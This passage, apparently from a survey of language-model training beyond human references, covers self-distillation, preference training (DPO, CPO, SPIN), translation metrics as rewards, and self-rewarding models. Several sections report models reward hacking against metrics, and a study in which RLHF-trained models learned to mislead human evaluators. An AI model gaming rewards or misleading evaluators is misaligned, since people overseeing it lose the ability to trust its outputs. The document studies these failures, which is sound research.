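Rewriting the tool-use data made little difference to performance on tool use itself, but it mattered more for other abilities. Training on the original data lowered accuracy in mathematics from 29.4% to 21.5%, while training on the rewritten data lowered it only to 29.1%.

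Later self-distillation methods change the target probabilities as well as the text. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a model, a student that is given only the question and a teacher that is also given the reference. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's at each token. They report higher accuracy on new tasks than with SFT, and much less forgetting.

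Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, could not confirm the first part. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on tool use and three sets of science questions. Models learned less with the method than with SFT in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. After training on tool use, three of the four models did forget less with the method, but for one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the new task fell from 52.6% to 35.1%.

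Zhu and colleagues suggest that the method needs a starting model with some ability at the task, because a weak student writes wrong answers that the teacher can't usefully correct. Their results don't fit this well, since Llama was the second-best model at tool use before training and the only one that got worse. Each group also found that its own method worked best, so differences in how carefully they tuned the competing methods may be part of the explanation.

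Their alternative returns to the reference text. As in SFT, the student is given the reference up to a certain token, but it is trained to match the teacher's whole distribution over the next token. Unlike SFT's target, that distribution gives some probability to a good synonym. Their method beat SFT in 10 of the 16 combinations, and its average over the four tasks was 0.6 to 1.8 points higher than SFT's for every model. The largest gains were in tool use.

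None of these methods protects a model from a wrong reference. The teacher's prompt presents the reference as the correct response, so with the Martelly sentence the teacher would presumably favour "CEP" much as SFT does. The methods reduce the damage from unfamiliar text, but a developer still has to find the bad references some other way.

### Small, carefully chosen sets

In 2023, small sets of excellent answers seemed to be the strongest evidence for using human references. LIMA, a set of about 1,000 prompts with carefully selected, mostly human-written answers, became a standard argument that a model acquires its knowledge before fine-tuning and needs only a few good examples of how to use it. Gekhman and colleagues observed that models learn new facts slowly during fine-tuning, which fits that view.

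LIMA worked less well on a model that could already follow instructions. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on LIMA and three other general datasets, using either the original answers or the model's own rewrites of them. GPT-4 compared the model's responses, before and after training, with those of an older OpenAI model. Before training, Llama won 66.0% of the comparisons.

| Training set | Main source of answers | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
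|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | People, carefully selected | 41.3% | 59.4% |
| Dolly | Employees of Databricks, a software company | 22.1% | 61.6% |
| Alpaca | An older OpenAI model | 27.6% | 65.1% |
| OpenHermes | Mostly GPT-4 | 65.3% | 72.9% |

Careful selection helped, since LIMA did much less damage than Dolly. LIMA also did less damage than Alpaca, whose references were written by a model, so model-written references aren't necessarily better. But LIMA's original answers still lowered the model's score by 25 points, and even the rewritten ones left it below where it started. Only the rewritten OpenHermes answers raised the score above its starting point.

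GPT-4, the judge, may give higher scores to answers that resemble a language model's, so the human sets may score lower here than they would with human judges. This doesn't affect the safety results, because Yang and colleagues checked for refusals by matching keywords. When they added text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, the starting model still gave safe responses to 88.9% of harmful requests. This fell to 58.1% after training on LIMA's original answers and to 78.1% after training on the rewritten ones.

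## Training on preferences between outputs

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model no signal that a particular reference output is bad. A preference label comparing the reference with another output can provide that signal, as long as the reference isn't automatically labeled as better.

### Learning from people's choices

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. People who write long posts there often add a short summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". The researchers used these summaries as the references and kept 123,169 posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens.

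They first fine-tuned a model on the references. Paid labellers then saw a post with two summaries and chose the better one. The summaries came from the references and from several models, including the one in training, and the published dataset contains 64,832 such choices. Next came a reward model, a copy of the fine-tuned summariser altered to output a single number $r$. If $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser, its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the labeller's choice:

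$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when both summaries have the same reward and 0.13 when the preferred summary's reward is higher by 2. The researchers shifted the rewards so that the reference summaries' average reward was zero. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the summariser's average reward, with the usual KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model.

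Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been fine-tuned. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the rewards, the figure was about 65% even after a correction for its longer summaries. Labellers gave 45% of that model's summaries the top mark of 7, compared with 23% of the references and 20% of the summaries by a fine-tuned model of the same size. The last two figures are close, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly reproduces the quality of its references.

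These references were easy to beat because the labellers judged how well a summary would inform somebody who couldn't read the post, whereas the posters wrote for people who had it in front of them. Stiennon and colleagues didn't train a model on better references for comparison. Collecting the labellers' choices took thousands of hours, and they say they couldn't afford to buy an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations too. Their results show that training on preferences beat imitating Reddit users' summaries, but carefully written references might have closed some of the gap.

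### Pushing the reward too far

The reward model only approximates the labellers' preferences. To test how far it could be trusted, Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier version of it to train summarisers with progressively weaker KL penalties. The summaries improved at first. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains while labellers liked the summaries less, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

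The reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people made small edits that improved a summary, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, almost as often as human evaluators preferred it (84.1%). When the edits also made the summary shorter, those rates fell to 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. A summariser can get a higher score from a model with this bias by writing more.

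Selecting summaries by ROUGE, which measures similarity to the references, worked even less well. Quality stopped improving sooner and at a much lower level. ROUGE matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs from the fine-tuned models but only about 50% of pairs from the model trained on preferences, which is no better than chance. The reward model still matched them on 62% of the latter pairs. Once outputs are better than the references, similarity to the references may be a very poor guide to which output is best.

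### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the same pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. At the KL-penalised optimum $p^*$, an output's reward equals $\beta\log\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$, where $p_0$ is the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every output to a given input. That term cancels in the difference between two rewards, which is all that the Bradley–Terry formula needs. Replacing $p^*$ with the model in training, $p_\theta$, gives the DPO loss:

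$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The first fraction measures how much the winner's probability has changed since training began, and the second does the same for the loser. The factor $\beta$ converts these changes into rewards, so with a small $\beta$ the probabilities must change a lot to express a given preference. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference in reward into the probability that the winner is preferred to the loser.

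In the earlier example with three outputs and $\beta = 1$, the optimum raised the best output's probability from 0.20 to 0.53 and lowered the worst's from 0.50 to 0.18. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.97 and −1.03. Their difference is 2, which equals the difference between the two outputs' true rewards.

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight that depends on how badly the model currently ranks the pair. The weight starts at one half and approaches zero as the preferred output becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight.

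DPO's loss can fall even as the model becomes less likely to write the winner, a weakness that matters for translation. For example, if the winner's probability halves while the loser's falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the loss at $\beta = 1$ drops from 0.69 to 0.18. The lost probability goes to other texts, which nobody has compared.

On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, a model trained with DPO beat the references about 61% of the time. The best result with a reward model and reinforcement learning was 57%. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone gave no significant improvement, which suggests that the rejected ones were useful too. GPT-4 agreed with people roughly as often as people agreed with each other, though one version of the prompt favoured longer summaries than people did. But on CNN/DM articles, the same DPO model beat the reference highlights only 36% of the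 time. Those highlights are poor references, so learning what labellers liked on Reddit didn't make the model a good summariser of news.

### Letting the reference lose

Xu and colleagues built translation preference pairs in which the human reference could be either the winner or the loser. For each FLORES-200 sentence, they had the reference, a translation by GPT-4 and one by ALMA-13B-LoRA, the model they wanted to improve. They scored all three with KIWI-XXL and XCOMET. The translation with the highest average score became the winner, the one with the lowest became the loser, and they discarded the third. The references account for only 17% to 27% of the resulting data, depending on the language. Adding about a thousand pairs with human labels made little difference.

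If the FLORES "source" is a faulty translation of the English original, this procedure can reward a model for reproducing the error, as it presumably would with the Martelly sentence.

Xu and colleagues call their training method contrastive preference optimization (CPO). Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta\log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

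The first part is the DPO loss without the starting model, which saves the memory and time needed to run a second model. The second part is the ordinary SFT loss on the winner, which discourages the model from lowering the probabilities of both translations.

To justify dropping the starting model, Xu and colleagues prove that the first part of the CPO loss is, apart from a constant, an upper bound on a version of the DPO loss. That version replaces the starting model with an ideal one that already writes the preferred translations. Since no such model exists during training, the proof doesn't show that CPO and ordinary DPO lead to the same result.

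DPO and CPO emphasise different pairs from the first step. Suppose ALMA assigns its own translation a log-probability of −10 and GPT-4's translation −40, with $\beta = 0.1$. DPO starts with a weight of 0.5 whichever translation is preferred. CPO's preference term has a weight of 0.95 if GPT-4's translation is preferred and 0.05 if ALMA's is. CPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the model assigns the worse translation a higher probability. This may partly explain why leaving ALMA's outputs out of the data clearly hurt translation from English.

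The table shows average scores on WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022:

| | From English, KIWI-XXL | From English, XCOMET | Into English, KIWI-XXL | Into English, XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 83.47 | 92.85 | 80.10 | 85.77 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 93.23 | 82.60 | 89.41 |
| ALMA, starting model | 82.66 | 92.76 | 81.50 | 86.74 |
| After SFT on the winners | 82.42 | 92.54 | 81.99 | 88.40 |
| After DPO | 82.07 | 92.25 | 81.36 | 86.58 |
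| After CPO | 85.74 | 94.05 | 82.43 | 89.11 |

When translating from English, only CPO helped. When translating into English, plain SFT on the preferred translations achieved about 70% of CPO's gain on XCOMET, so much of the benefit there came from having better texts to imitate.

The rejected translations also had to be good. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of the preferred translations damaged by deleting and swapping words, the KIWI-XXL score for translation from English reached only 83.13. A model that already translates well rarely makes such errors, so it learns little from being trained to avoid them.

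*Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* (Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with another translation model, TowerInstruct-7B, and pairs that contained no human references. Each pair consisted of the best and worst translations from up to six systems, ranked by the average score of two versions of XCOMET. In translation from English, the XCOMET score again fell slightly after SFT on the best translations, from 85.32 to 85.11. It rose to 86.14 after DPO and 86.43 after CPO, so DPO's failure on ALMA doesn't seem to be general. But DPO also lowered chrF, which measures overlap with the reference, from 52.25 to 49.90. Adding the SFT term to DPO brought chrF back up to 52.42.

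### One metric as both teacher and examiner

The scores in the table come from the same metrics used to choose the preferred outputs, so they could have risen because the model learned what those metrics reward. Xu and colleagues offer several replies to this objection.

They repeated the training with pairs chosen by KIWI-XXL alone and by XCOMET alone. Both versions improved on both metrics by similar amounts. This result is weak reassurance because the two metrics are closely related, but scores also rose on BLEURT, which comes from a different family of metrics.

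They also argue that metrics can't be easy to game, since SFT and DPO on the same data failed to raise scores for translation from English, and that CPO therefore presumably hasn't benefited from metric bias either. This doesn't follow, because a method that learns little from the pairs won't pick up the metrics' biases, but one that learns more may pick them up along with the metrics' good judgements.

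The best reply is a human evaluation in which four bilingual speakers each scored 100 Chinese-to-English items from 0 to 6, without knowing which model had written which translation. The average rose from 4.86 for ALMA to 5.16 for ALMA-R, the model after CPO. ALMA-R's translation was better on 37.5% of the items, worse on 22.2%, and tied on the rest. So the improvement was real for Chinese to English, but no human evaluation covered translation from English, where the average KIWI-XXL gain was larger.

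Whether ALMA-R matches GPT-4, as the metrics suggest, is a separate question. Agrawal and colleagues had one professional linguist per language pair score translations of 200 texts from WMT 2023:

| | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.98 | 79.12 |
| Google Translate | 86.87 | 79.85 |
| TowerInstruct-13B | 86.53 | 69.12 |
| ALMA-R | 84.96 | 66.02 |
| TowerInstruct-7B | 83.32 | 68.66 |

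The differences for German were not statistically significant, but for Chinese–English ALMA-R came last, 13 points behind GPT-4. Each column is one person's opinion, up to a quarter of the Chinese texts themselves had problems, and several of the researchers worked at Unbabel, which makes TowerInstruct. Even so, a gap that large is hard to reconcile with parity between ALMA-R and GPT-4.

By the same ratings, the metrics often failed to pick the best translation. The average of KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, the score that Xu and colleagues had used, picked a translation that the linguist ranked first (or tied for first) for 45.5% of the English texts and 46.6% of the Chinese ones. Because of ties, a random choice would have succeeded roughly a quarter of the time in English–German and well over a third of the time in Chinese–English. Always picking Google Translate would have succeeded more than half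 the time in Chinese–English. The metrics have some value for training, but they added little here when choosing among strong translations into English.

Choosing winners by a narrower criterion also turns many references into losers. Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024), in *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, used coverage, the share of source words that a program could match to words in the translation. Human translations often had the lowest coverage, and most of the winners came from ChatGPT. After DPO on these pairs, ALMA-13B omitted less according to GPT-4, but its COMET scores fell slightly. Coverage can be low because a translator left something out or because they rephrased a sentence well, and choosing by coverage penalises both.

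### When the reference always wins

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is often grouped with these methods because its loss has the same form as DPO's. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) treat the reference as the preferred output in every pair and the model's own output as the rejected one. After each round, the improved model generates new rejected outputs and replaces $p_0$ in the loss.

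Chen and colleagues prove that training settles only when the model's outputs have the same distribution as the references. With the version of the loss that they used, one ideal round gives

$$p_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto p_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $q$ is the reference distribution, $p_t$ is the model after round $t$, and $\lambda$ plays the part of $\beta$. In the example with three outputs, the starting model had an average reward of 0.7 and the references 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$, a single round takes the model all the way down to 0.5. At $\lambda = 2$ it gets to 0.59, and later rounds take it the rest of the way. Swamy and colleagues' finding that a simplified SPIN has the same average update as SFT points in the same direction.

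SPIN nevertheless raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, while more SFT on the same data added less than one point. The study describes its references as human data, but they come from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models. The references were thus probably better than the outputs of the small model being trained, which is when SPIN should help. Chen and colleagues themselves write that a fixed human target "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance.

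SPIN and CPO can use exactly the same texts. When the model's output is better than the human reference, SPIN trains the model away from that output, whereas CPO can reinforce it if the metric scores it higher than the reference.

### Pairs of weak outputs

A preference pair may be useful even if neither output is as good as what the model can already write. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference between the two outputs can indicate which way the model should improve.

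In their simplest experiment, the researchers counted bold section headings and treated more headings as better. Llama 3.2 3B normally averaged 5.9 headings per response. They trained it on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two. They also trained Llama models on pairs of answers by older, weaker models and measured the trained models' average score on eight benchmarks.

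| | Before training | After SFT on the winners | After DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold headings per response | 5.9 | 4.4 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, benchmark average | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, benchmark average | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT on the weak winners lowered the models' quality towards that of the winners, while DPO on the same winners improved the models. Reversing the preference in the headings pairs cut the number of headings to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged, so the direction of the preference caused the effect. But training on the original pairs went too far. The model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading, because the pairs favored more headings and contained nothing about when to stop.

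At a larger scale, Geng and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Tülu 3's developers had made their preference data with much larger models and a GPT-4o judge. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from two Qwen 2.5 models and always labelled the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Training on these pairs raised the average score over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 reached with the original data.

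The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, twice the starting model's 31.2, so the improvement in math could be ordinary learning from a better source. That explanation fits the improvement in instruction following less well, because training raised the starting model's score from 71.3 to 78.6 even though Qwen scored only 64.0.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Describe the student and two teachers as arrows, and let the cosine of the angle between an arrow and the correct direction measure its accuracy. Training moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. If their cosines are 0.3 and 0.1, the difference between the teachers still points towards the correct answer by 0.2, even though both are poor. Write $\alpha_0$ for the student's cosine, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the better and worse teachers',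 and $s$ for how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own. Training can help when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 s$$

For a student at 0.5, $s$ must be below 0.3, and for a student at 0.9 it must be below about 0.04, so the stronger the student already is, the less its teachers' mistakes can resemble its own. With very many dimensions, randomly chosen errors are nearly orthogonal, so the proof works for most pairs of teachers.

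Human errors are not entirely random, so a good summary and a poor one may both add facts that the article lacks. Training on such a pair can't teach a model to stop adding them. Geng and colleagues used only model outputs, so their results don't establish that weak human references would work as the preferred outputs. But the results suggest that a mediocre reference, paired with something worse in a relevant way, might still improve a model that SFT on the same reference would harm. Pairs of better outputs don't always help, either. Training the Tülu model to prefer the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's answers over those of the 14- or 32-billion-parameter Qwen made it worse.

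### Metrics as rewards in translation systems

By 2025, developers were training translation systems directly on metric scores. *RIVAL* (2025) lists several examples, including one that gives each token its own reward based on the severity of the errors that XCOMET marks. Metrics take little enough compute to score millions of outputs, and they can be surprisingly accurate for their size. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested a version of CometKiwi with 550 million parameters on pairs of translations that people had scored similarly. It chose the better translation about as often as much larger language models did in German, and more often than they did in Chinese.

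The choice of metric affects how a system writes. In *Google Translate's Research Submission to WMT2025*, Finkelstein, Kovacs and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on synthetic translations, then used reinforcement learning with several metrics as rewards. By changing the mix of reference-based and reference-free metrics, they could make the translations more literal or more creative. They chose the creative version as their main entry because they expected people to prefer text that flows naturally, even though it risked being less accurate. They had to make this choice through the reward because human references didn't determine it.

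A metric that has shaped a system can no longer measure it fairly. Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues (2025), in *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task*, give an unusually clear illustration. They sampled 64 translations of each document from their own model, ranked them by the MBR rule with COMET, and used the ranking to build pairs for CPO. At test time they sampled 128 translations of each segment and let XCOMET make the final choice. Three metrics measured the gain from each step (for MetricX, lower is better):

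| | XCOMET | ReMedy | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.739 | 0.632 | 10.43 |
| After CPO | 0.754 | 0.641 | 9.54 |
| CPO with retrieved human translations in the prompt | 0.756 | 0.641 | 9.53 |
| The same, with XCOMET choosing the output | 0.834 | 0.644 | 9.28 |

The last step appears to improve scores five times as much as CPO on XCOMET, but it improves them less than a third as much on the other two metrics. Guttmann and colleagues warn about this and report the other metrics for that reason. CPO improved scores on all three metrics, although its preference pairs were built with a model related to XCOMET.

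Reinforcement learning can do more damage than choosing among samples, because the model keeps adapting to whatever scores well. This probably explains the large gap between Shy-hunyuan-MT's automatic and human rankings. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects bad translations that MetricX scores highly and reports that these scoring errors lead to reward hacking, in which the model learns during training to exploit the metric's mistakes.

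Better judges exist now. *Hy-MT3* reproduces results from WMT's 2026 comparison of evaluation methods, which averages each method's agreement with human judgements of systems and of segments. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.830 without using references, while XCOMET scored 0.681 and the older CometKiwi 0.575. A more accurate judge should be a better source of rewards, but these scores were measured on translations that had not been optimised against the judge.

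### What raters fail to notice

Preference training is limited by how well people judge outputs rather than how well they write them. How serious this limit is depends on the kind of mistake raters make.

Random labeling mistakes do little harm. Suppose people would choose the better output 90% of the time, but a fifth of the labels are flipped at random. The better output then wins 74% of the labels, and a reward model learns a gap of about 1.0 between the two outputs instead of 2.2. It still ranks them correctly, and more data makes the ranking more certain. Geng and colleagues found something similar in practice. They always labeled the larger model's answer as better, which differed from GPT-4o's labels on about a fifth of the pairs, but training on either set of labels gave nearly the same average score.

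Mistakes that raters share are worse. If most raters prefer a convincing wrong answer to a clumsy correct one, collecting more labels only reinforces the wrong ranking in the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after ordinary training on human feedback, even though no one had prompted or trained the model to deceive. This is more troubling than the length bias in the Reddit experiment, where labellers could see that the over-optimised summaries were bad. If evaluators are fooled, the win rate won't fall to reveal the problem, and a high win rate over human references may partly measure how persuasive the model has become.

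Stiennon and colleagues suggested training models to help people evaluate outputs that are hard to judge unaided. Translation shows why people need help even with short texts. In the *Hy-MT3* experiment with ten professional annotators, an annotator's ranking of two translations of the same text matched the final expert scores only 54.7% of the time on average. Equal scores probably counted as misses, which would make this figure slightly too low. A model judge that checks each translation against a list of possible errors matched the expert scores on 59.9% of the pairs, a higher rate than seven of the ten annotators achieved.

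A judge like this could point out errors for a person to confirm, but the experiment tested it working alone. The experiment also can't show that the judge finds errors that people miss. Translation experts made the final scores by revising the annotators' scores, so finding a real error that the experts and annotators all missed would have counted against the judge.

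## Training on a model's own selected outputs

Preference training depends on a person or a model recognising the better output. In mathematics and programming, a developer can often replace that judgement with a mechanical check and use whatever passes as training text. The usual loop has four steps:

1. The model writes several outputs for each input.
2. A verifier checks them, for example by running unit tests or comparing the final answer with an answer key.
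3. Training raises the probability of the outputs that passed.
4. The improved model writes new outputs, and the loop repeats.

If the verifier makes no mistakes and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, every selected text has a reward of 1, so the average reward of the training texts no longer limits the model.

If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and gets eight attempts, it has a $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 83\%$ chance of at least one success and finds 1.6 correct solutions on average. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, the chance of any success falls to 8%. A problem it never solves adds nothing to the training set. A problem with a 90% success rate adds 7.2 solutions on average, so developers often limit the number they keep per problem. The attempts also have to differ from each other, because eight copies of the same attempt would have only a 20% chance of including a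 success.

Solutions with bad reasoning can also pass a check of the final answer. A model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 90% chance of choosing the right option at least once in eight attempts. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding only the final answer is not enough to make a model's written reasoning support that answer.

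### Human and model solutions to the same problems

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran this loop with Google's PaLM 2 models on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. The models made 32 attempts at each mathematics problem and 64 at each programming problem, and the researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. In each round, they trained the original model on the newest solutions. This worked about as well on APPS as continuing to train the previous round's model, and better on a different programming test.

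Training on the models' solutions worked substantially better than training on the human ones, but the training data included several model solutions per problem and only one human solution. To remove this difference, Singh and colleagues took the roughly 5,000 MATH questions that the larger model, PaLM 2-L, had solved at least once. They trained it on one solution per question, either the human one or a randomly chosen correct one of its own. Training on its own solutions still gave better results.

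The human solutions in MATH are presumably correct, so errors in them don't explain this. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model's own solutions are closer to what it would normally write, which fits with Mistral learning more from human solutions after rewording them itself. But a model can also learn more from another model's solutions than from human ones. The smaller PaLM 2-S did so with one PaLM 2-L solution per question, even though the human set covered more questions.

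The fairer comparison left out about a third of the training questions because PaLM 2-L had never solved them. For those questions, the only correct solutions available were human ones. The training loop also relied on people for the problems, answer keys and tests.

More rounds helped a little in mathematics. PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat these runs, so differences this small may be noise. On APPS, accuracy on new problems fell after the first round while accuracy on the training problems kept rising, probably because the model was overfitting to a small set of problems.

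### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used far more training of this kind and started without demonstrations. It trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned, directly on rewards to produce R1-Zero. The model wrote 16 outputs per question. A program rewarded each output for giving a correct answer or passing a set of tests, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

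The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also learns from failures. It compares each output's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 outputs are correct, each correct output has an $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, it has 3.87 and the others have −0.26, so a rare success has a larger effect. When all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

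During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its outputs grew much longer, and it began to check earlier steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not fine-tuned it on examples of this. The base model's training text may have contained such examples, since DeepSeek says it included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

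The reward didn't account for whether people could follow the reasoning. R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and the model was also weak at writing and open questions. DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model with several thousand curated examples. R1-Zero generated the reasoning in these examples, and a filter kept outputs that were readable and had correct answers. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results.

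DeepSeek gives mainly commercial reasons for this step. It says users like first-person reasoning, but acknowledges that this style may also make them trust the model too much.

The table shows scores after each stage of training. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows instructions. In ArenaHard, a model judge compares different answers to the same user request.

| | AIME 2024 | Chinese olympiad (CNMO) | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
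|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Base model after curated examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 77.0 |
| After rewards for reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| After SFT on broader data | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| After final rewards (R1) | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 92.3 |

A few thousand examples gave the base model much of R1-Zero's mathematical ability and far better instruction following. DeepSeek blames the small number of examples for the remaining gap in mathematics. Later training closed the gap on AIME, but R1 still finished nine points below R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. It also scored 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 75.8 for R1-Zero. A reward for staying in one language slightly reduced performance as well, so DeepSeek seems to have given up some accuracy for readability.

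DeepSeek also argues that human solutions are poor SFT targets because they often omit reflection and checking. This is plausible, but these training stages don't test it, since the curated reasoning came from R1-Zero.

The ArenaHard score jumped in the last stage, when DeepSeek added a learned reward for helpfulness. An earlier DeepSeek model had labelled the preference pairs for that reward using ArenaHard's prompt format, so part of the gain may come from learning to score well with this kind of judge. DeepSeek used the learned rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

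### When the model is its own judge

Most requests to a chatbot have no reference answer to check against, so Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had the same model write answers and score them. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair for DPO.

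| | After SFT | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

The win rate doubled, but so did the length of the answers, and GPT-4, which judged them, can be biased towards longer answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and favoured the later versions more strongly. That suggests a real improvement, although people can be biased towards longer answers too. The model got slightly worse at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues think their method mostly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and they expect the gains to level off eventually, though two rounds were too few to show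 this.

The wording of the rubric strongly affected the model's scoring. A model fine-tuned only on the human answers agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when the prompt added up points, but on only 26.6% when it described five levels of quality. Guessing would give about 50% if there were no ties, so the second prompt probably produced many equal scores. Training also required pairs of answers, because adding only the best answers to the training data did not help.

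Later methods are meant to make the judging more precise or keep the preference pairs informative. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model judges each step of a mathematical solution, because judging whole answers had worked poorly for mathematics. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) combines outputs from past and future versions of the model, so that the preferred and rejected outputs don't both come from the current version.

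In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how good the judge has to be. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer safely, treated GPT-5's verdicts as correct, and deliberately flipped some of the model's own labels. With unaltered labels, which matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, the quality of the answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2% over three rounds. At 80.6% agreement it barely rose, and at 72.1% it fell by 13.3 points. Training started to do harm at a different level of agreement for a smaller model, so these percentages aren't a general rule.

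To find out why quality fell, Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a frozen copy of the judge. The first round was the same in both versions. Over the next two rounds, with initial agreement at 72.1%, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge kept changing along with the writer, and by 0.1 points when the judge was frozen. At this level of agreement, the bad labels alone did little damage, much like random labelling mistakes in ordinary preference training. Most of the harm came from the model becoming a worse judge and then learning from its own worse judgments.

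A model can also reward its own answers without a rubric, based on its confidence in them or how often its attempts reach them. In the example with a 20% success rate, suppose that another 40% of attempts share one wrong answer. An answer key would select the correct attempts, but a majority vote would usually select the shared mistake. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that these rewards make a model's likely answers even more likely. With every method they tried, performance rose and then fell, and changing the settings only altered when the fall began.

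Training on a small set of problems avoided the collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers were all wrong. In a preliminary test, he and colleagues also got sustained improvement from a model that verified its own answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), however, describes it as an open question whether training a model's own verifier removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

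### Verifiers for different tasks

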